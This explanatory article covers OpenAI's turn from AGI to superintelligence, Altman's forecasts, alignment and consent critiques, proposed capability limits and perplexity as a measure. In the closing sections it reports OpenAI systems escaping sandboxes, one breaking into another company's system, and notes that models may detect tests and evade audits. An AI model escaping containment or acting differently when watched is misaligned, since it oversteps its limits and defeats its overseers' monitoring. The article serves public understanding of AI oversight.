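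If AGI is close and won't change much, a company that wants to inspire people needs a more distant goal. But in his answer, Altman also placed the danger in superintelligence rather than AGI. A month later, in "Reflections", he announced that OpenAI was aiming for superintelligence. The safety promises in OpenAI's Charter were all about AGI, and "Reflections" contained no new ones.

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft allowed it to end some of Microsoft's rights by declaring that it had achieved AGI. The Verge's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says ‘we know how to build AGI’* suggested that playing down the meaning of AGI might therefore help OpenAI by making it easier to declare. But the two companies had reportedly agreed on a very different test from the one in OpenAI's Charter. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* described the test as AI able to generate at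 least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI was losing money, so it could not yet meet that test.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft made "AGI" a risky word to use loosely. Altman added a footnote to "Three Observations" saying he did not intend to change the definitions that governed the relationship with Microsoft. He could use "superintelligence" without that disclaimer. Siegler had already joked that superintelligence was "the artist formerly known as" AGI, with less baggage.

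The problems with the term "AGI" probably best explain why Altman chose the word "superintelligence", and the reasoning models best explain why he felt able to announce the goal when he did. Both explanations are consistent with OpenAI's need for money, which made an ambitious goal useful under any name.

### How the forecasts have held up

In "Reflections", Altman wrote that in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. By June he was claiming success, writing that the year had seen agents "that can do real cognitive work". He was right about programming, where agents became important products. OpenAI later moved resources from its side projects to its own coding agent, Codex.

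The claim about companies' output is harder to accept for 2025. eWeek, citing TIME, reported that OpenAI's revenue from businesses passed its revenue from consumers for the first time in July 2026. That is good evidence that companies wanted the technology, but it came a year later than the forecast and measures their spending rather than their output.

Altman forecast that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that could "figure out novel insights". This came true. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). His forecast for 2027, robots that can do tasks in the real world, isn't due yet. In the podcast interview that Long reported, Altman expected robots to have their ChatGPT moment in two or three years, but a robot could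 do useful work well before it became a mass product.

Altman has also moved his forecast for AGI earlier. In January 2025 he expected it "during this president's term", VentureBeat reported, which ends in January 2029. In an August 2026 interview for Heath's TIME profile, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), he said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of that year.

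At the launch of Astra, Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, and told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era". When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Days earlier, Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", as quoted in AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*.

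This makes the end-of-2026 forecast almost impossible to get wrong, because Altman predicted what OpenAI would call one of its own unreleased systems, and the company can choose any label. The Charter's definition would be a harder test because outsiders could check the result.

OpenAI has set more specific targets for automating research. It aimed to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026, and Pachocki said in August that Astra met that goal, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026). The next target is a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028.

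## What limits does OpenAI accept on that aim, and what do critics say?

OpenAI published a softer version of its March 2028 target in a June 2026 plan, *Built for broad benefit*. Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction" of the company's research alongside its staff. The three main goals they listed were to build an automated AI researcher, accelerate the economy, and give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They did not use the word "superintelligence", although Altman had called OpenAI a superintelligence research company a year earlier.

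OpenAI may still reach superintelligence by pursuing its first goal, an AI able to do AI research, since such a system could help build a more capable successor. But Altman and Pachocki described frontier capability as "only part of the job", and thought the bigger task was to turn it into tools people could use.

### What the aim commits OpenAI to

OpenAI's formal mission still refers to AGI. When the company finished restructuring in October 2025, its board chair, Bret Taylor, restated the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Taylor wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, remained in control of the business. Altman repeated the mission in *Our principles* (2026) in April and confirmed it in September in an interview for Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

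The mission applies to superintelligence, because an autonomous system far better than people at nearly everything would also meet the Charter's definition of AGI. It doesn't oblige OpenAI to build such a system, and its only condition is that the technology should benefit everyone. A director could cite that condition to stop a dangerous project, and a colleague who thought the project would cure diseases could cite it to continue it.

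Altman accepted a more specific limit in "Our principles". He expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He didn't explain what would trigger such a period. He also wrote that OpenAI would update its positions as it learned more, so the company can drop this limit on its own, though he promised to be open about when and why its principles changed.

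### Can anyone align it?

The most serious objection to OpenAI's aim is that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system do what people want. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about this for many years, takes the strongest position. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be "an unprecedented catastrophe".

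In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman proposed first solving alignment, so that AI systems learn to act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term", and then making access wide, with users having a lot of freedom within broad bounds set by society. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman did not address the technical side at all, and asked how he proposed to solve alignment.

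He also thought the two steps contradicted each other. If someone asked a superintelligent system to help them buy up all the housing in a town, a system that acts on what people collectively want might refuse, while one that gives its user a lot of freedom might help. Altman's answer is that society would set bounds. Laws already work this way, so the contradiction doesn't rule out the plan, but the bounds would have to exist before everyone had access. Altman wrote only that the sooner the conversation about them started, the better.

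Mowshowitz also worried that, with wide access, people might gradually lose control as they handed more and more decisions to AI systems that were better at making them. This could happen even if every system were aligned to obey its user.

Some of Altman's critics questioned whether he had described the alignment problem correctly. He gave social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI because they exploit people's short-term preferences. But a feed that keeps people scrolling is doing what its owner wants, so the example is mainly about a company's incentives. The forecaster Eli Lifland, whom Mowshowitz quoted, was more concerned that developers would be unable to align superintelligence with any goal at all, a problem that would remain even if every company had good intentions.

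OpenAI accepts much of this objection. It wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it was cautious about assuming "alignment by default" and that lessons from earlier models might not hold for later ones. It proposes to study the problem by experiment. Rediff (2025) reported that OpenAI made this case again in a November 2025 post on superintelligence. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki added that people would need to work alongside AI systems to make enough progress on alignment, which was also the idea behind the Superalignment team.

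But an automated researcher could also speed up the development of more capable models. Five months later, Pachocki gave critics some support. According to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, he wrote that AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that these might come faster than advances in monitoring and safety. If he is right, OpenAI's method for solving alignment also requires someone to slow down the rest of the research.

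Altman told Fortune in September 2026 that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible safety case, meaning an argument backed by evidence that people can control and monitor the model and that it follows human intent. This condition is stricter than his 2025 plan because it applies to training as well as release, but OpenAI would judge its own safety case.

### Did anyone ask the public?

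In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of deep learning; Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; and Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama.

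A list of signatures can't show what the public thinks, because people choose whether to sign. However, the argument for consent doesn't depend on most people being opposed. People can decline to use ChatGPT, but they can't opt out of living in a world with superintelligence, so its developers should have to get permission first.

OpenAI has agreed since 2023 that the public should have a say. In its May post that year, it wanted people everywhere to set the bounds and default behaviour of AI systems democratically, but admitted that it didn't yet know how to design a process for this. In April 2026 Altman wrote that key decisions about AI should be made democratically and "not just made by AI labs". By November 2026 OpenAI had extended this to capability, arguing that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

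The November position is closer to the signatories' than it first appears, because a society that set the limit at human level would in effect ban superintelligence. The main disagreement is over whether development should continue until society decides. The Statement would stop it, while OpenAI would carry on. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They still had no procedure for asking the public, so for now OpenAI decides whether to continue.

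### Is it promotion?

Other critics think the talk of superintelligence mostly serves the companies. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025), an essay in the magazine Noema, argued that tech "prophets" present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Such a story would help a company whether or not it was true. People who believed it would see no point in opposing superintelligence, and investors and governments would have reason to fund and listen to the few labs they thought could make it safe.

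OpenAI published its June 2026 plan after announcing its intention to sell shares to the public. Zhao Ying, a Chinese financial journalist, suggested in *OpenAI官宣IPO后，Altman发文阐述“三大目标”* ("After OpenAI announces IPO, Altman sets out 'three goals'") that the plan was partly public relations. Zhao noted that Altman and Pachocki wanted power to be widely shared but offered no mechanism for balancing this against OpenAI's commercial interests.

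In "Our principles" Altman conceded that some of OpenAI's behaviour looks "weird", such as buying huge amounts of compute while its revenue is relatively small. He attributed this behaviour to a belief in universal prosperity, a motive outsiders can't check, though they can check the company's results. By September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Altman told Fortune he hadn't expected this so soon.

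That result makes it hard to argue that the technology is mostly hype. It doesn't establish that superintelligence is close, since mathematics is one domain and the definition requires nearly all of them. It also has no bearing on O'Sullivan's other complaints, because a company can build a system that is brilliant at mathematics without superintelligence being inevitable, and without being good at keeping it under control. The evidence on control from 2026 is discouraging. That July, an OpenAI system escaped its sandbox (a closed-off test environment) during an evaluation and got into another company's system. Altman called this OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call.

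### From licences to limits

Altman's view of requiring government approval for AI has changed since 2023. In May of that year, six days before OpenAI proposed an international inspectorate, he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him about adopting a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval, and Altman replied that it would be "disastrous". The question invited that answer, and he was rejecting a burdensome version of licensing rather than every version, but he no longer sounded like he was asking for a licensing agency.

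His support for international rules has been steadier. In June 2026 he and Pachocki wrote that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when safety work needs time to catch up. In September he asked the UN Security Council for shared standards on frontier AI.

In October 2026 he described three possible futures to OpenAI's staff, as first reported in The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Long Yue retold the report in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* ("Altman sets out three 'endgames' for AI"):

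- An international body modelled on the IAEA would enforce safety standards. Altman favoured this option.
- The leading labs would in effect merge, or share their output through one institution, as physicists do at CERN. Altman named this plan after Demis Hassabis, the former head of DeepMind.
- The first company to build self-improving AI would use its wealth to take computing power away from everyone else. Altman called this obviously bad and said he had included it for completeness.

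According to Long, Altman said OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to promote. He also said that the first two required large-scale coordination, and that OpenAI could not let its competitors gain on it in the meantime. This account comes from anonymous sources, but it fits OpenAI's public support for limits that apply to everyone.

OpenAI published its most detailed version of that position on 30 November 2026. Altman and Brockman proposed two principles, which Downes quoted in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). One was that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the other was that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. *OpenAI wants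 limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) says the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

Altman and Brockman also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. OpenAI had argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence might be impossible, and Altman had made building it the company's aim in 2025, but he was now naming a condition under which OpenAI would give up that aim.

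The first principle may have a loophole. If human ability includes what people can do with AI tools, each new model makes people more capable and so raises the limit on the next one. The limit would restrict new models only if Altman and Brockman measured what people can do without AI tools.

### Perplexity

To measure progress, OpenAI proposed perplexity, which is a score for how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The score depends on how much probability it gave to the one that actually came next. Developers usually work with the logarithm:

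log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability given to each correct token)

N is the number of tokens, and a lower score is better. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of what AI models can do comes from this ability to predict. He published OpenAI's internal scores for the first time, although they would help competitors gauge the company's progress. The table uses his figures as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The middle column converts them into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is standard.

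| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Model or milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | Model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Range where Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" |

Pachocki didn't know what those capabilities would be. He also expected current auditing methods to work less well in that range, partly because models would more often detect that they were being tested. He therefore proposed that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they reached a specific milestone in understanding AI behaviour. His example was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

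The scores are hard to compare between labs. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Two models that predict a passage equally well would have the same sum in the formula, say −100. A model that splits the passage into 125 tokens would then score 0.80, while one that splits it into 160 would score 0.625 and appear to have passed the range Pachocki was worried about. Labs could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens.

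The choice of test is a harder problem. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that OpenAI measured its scores on its own internal source code. Rivals can't run their models on that code unless OpenAI shares it, and OpenAI's models may have an advantage on code written in the company's own style. A shared limit would need a common set of texts that every lab had kept out of its training data.

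Perplexity also doesn't capture much of what makes recent models capable. It measures pretraining, and Pachocki acknowledged that letting a model reason before it answers doesn't improve the model's score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI released o1 and o3, the reasoning models that had made Altman so confident, in that time. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed all of that progress.

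Because scores have improved quickly since GPT-5.3, perplexity is a more useful warning sign now than it would have been in 2024. Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR, whom Mowshowitz quoted, called it a natural metric to set limits around. A colleague thought it much better than compute alone. Pachocki wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and the other measurements will have to cover reasoning.

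Altman and Brockman's first principle is supposed to limit a model's abilities relative to people's, but perplexity scores don't measure this. Someone would have to work out which abilities correspond to which scores, and so far developers have learned this only after training the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores.

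### What the November proposal leaves out

Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Downes dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That description is fair until somebody chooses a number. Going by Pachocki's own figures, a limit at 0.70 would stop developers just before the range that worried him. OpenAI already has a model at about 0.76, so that limit might soon affect its own plans.

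As a step towards a verifier, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Long reported could start by early 2027. It would support independent evaluators based inside the labs, but the companies disagree about whether it should run its own tests or leave testing to others. Inspectors would also need employees to talk to them openly. Long reported that some OpenAI staff had doubts about the company's commitment to safety after it fired three safety researchers whom it accused of improperly sharing information with outside organisations.

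The missing penalty matters most because a lab that ignored the limit would get ahead of those that obeyed it. Altman and Brockman themselves argued that rules had to be shared so that careful labs were not left behind. As evidence that OpenAI would stop when it had to, they cited its decision in September 2026 to pause training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox, which they wrote came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI had also paused training for two weeks that summer, after the July break-in. Both pauses followed an accident, but the proposed limits would require a lab to stop before anything went wrong.
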